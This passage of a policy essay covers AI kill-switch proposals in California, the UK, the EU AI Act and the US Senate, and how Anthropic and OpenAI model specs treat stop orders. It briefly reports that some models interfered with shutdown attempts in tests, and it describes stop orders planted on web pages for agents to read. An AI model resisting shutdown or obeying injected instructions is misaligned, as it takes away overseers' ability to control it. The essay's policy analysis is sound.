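In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts how the state and companies could ensure that dangerous models can be shut down. Under the group's recommendations, published on 18 November, companies would have to develop "verified" protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations also include independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

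These recommendations are not yet law. Their advantage over the federal bill is that somebody would verify the shutdown plan before an emergency, whereas the federal bill requires an audit only after the company has confirmed that it obeyed the order. Several of the largest developers are also in California, so the state can reach the people who control the account and service levels even when the servers are in another state.

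Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch that same September. The quotation in the headline ends with "created in the US", which points to a limit of any national switch. A British order could disconnect servers in Britain and perhaps make developers close British accounts, but it could not reach a server in Texas. If an agent attacked Britain from there, Britain would have to rely on the American authorities or the developer. That is a good reason not to expect much from a national switch, but a weaker reason to go without one. The delivery company's runaway agent could well be using a British account, in which case a British order might be enough to stop it.

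The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the people who use a "high-risk" AI system the power to stop it. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess who gets credit. Under Article 14, the person overseeing one must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. That person must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the system's design must help them stay alert to automation bias. The article contains no procedure for a government to order a stop from outside.

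Article 14 also requires a two-person check when a system identifies somebody remotely from their face or other physical features. The organisation using the system may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One person can therefore stop the system, but acting on a match takes two, much as one manager could stop a robot but releasing it took three. In policing, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm, the check does not apply if national or EU law considers it disproportionate.

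None of this is in force yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce a separate power over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. It can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum American penalty. But the procedure is meant for taking unsafe products off the market, and seems too slow for an agent that is already attacking someone.

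### Who should hold the switch?

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the developers decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul warned that such an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

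The case for letting companies order a shutdown is that they can act within minutes and know which accounts and servers are involved. But stopping a model loses them money and customers, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on others. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial. If a developer sees a 10% chance of $1 billion in harm to strangers and would lose $50 million by stopping, it should stop for the public's sake, because the expected harm is $100 million. But if courts are likely to make it pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss from carrying on is $10 million.

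A government doesn't lose that revenue, and supporters of H.R. 9917 argue that it needs a clear legal power before a crisis. Lieu's office cites a case in which the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. If that account is right, American officials can already stop some models by using a law written for another purpose. A dedicated law would at least define an incident, require a report to Congress and provide a route to court. It would also make shutdown orders easier to issue, and possibly more common.

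Supporters also expect the shutdown power to help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares it to brakes, which let people drive fast. The comparison holds if customers can trust that a model will be shut down only when it should be. A hospital that relies on a model would want to know who can turn it off, how much warning to expect and what the hospital could switch to.

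Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, pointed out to Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Anyone who uses the power often enough for it to be useful will therefore give some wrong orders. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, consider it dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. This matters less for a narrow stop, because the company can reverse a wrongly closed account in minutes.

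An independent commission could also order a shutdown. A California ballot initiative proposed in early 2026 would create one with seven appointed members, according to the Attorney General of California's *REGULATES CERTAIN LARGE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE (AI) COMPANIES* (2026). The California Legislative Analyst's Office lists emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm among the commission's powers. If a commission of that size decided by majority, four members would have to agree, so one politician would find it harder to misuse, but it would be slower to assemble at night. Its rules could let any member order a halt of a few hours and require a majority to extend it.

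The risk of a mistaken shutdown also grows with the number of governments that can order one. If Washington and all 50 states could each order a nationwide shutdown, and each had a 1% chance of issuing a mistaken order in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Lieu has asked companies whether they want the federal government or 50 states to do the job, but he opposes a federal law that would prevent states from setting stricter rules. One compromise would let a state order a model shut off only for accounts within its borders and leave nationwide orders to Washington. But an agent can attack computers in one state from an account in another, so a state would sometimes need federal help.

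### When somebody tells the model itself to stop

An order can also reach a model as text, typed by a user or hidden in a web page that an agent reads. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks them to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. By default, Claude should assume it isn't talking to Anthropic. If part of a user's message claims to come from the business that built the product, Claude should normally trust it no more than it trusts the user. Claude can be less wary when the supposed instruction is to be more cautious, because it would usually accept that request from a user anyway.

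As with the robots, a stop needs less proof than a release. Anthropic extends this asymmetry to theft. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights, it should stop helping but still not resist being shut down, even by the thief.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by source. In the September 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, a user who claimed to be the product's developer still counted as a user, and text from web pages, files and other programs had no authority by default. Without the second rule, a competitor could halt the delivery company's planning agent by putting a stop order on a web page about roadworks. That version also barred models from pursuing aims of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. A model working independently for a long time needed an agreed end point, at which it had to stop unless somebody renewed its permission.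 This resembles a keep-alive signal, but the model has to enforce it itself.

The model reads text that ordinary software has labeled to show which parts come from the developer and which from the user. Neither company relies on the model to check a digital signature, so anyone who controls the labeling software can give orders in the developer's name. A government should therefore send a shutdown order to the company's staff, who can verify it and act on the servers.

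Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, so the stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. Closing an account or cutting a server's power doesn't require that cooperation, provided the company's own AI agents can't change the software that carries out these actions.
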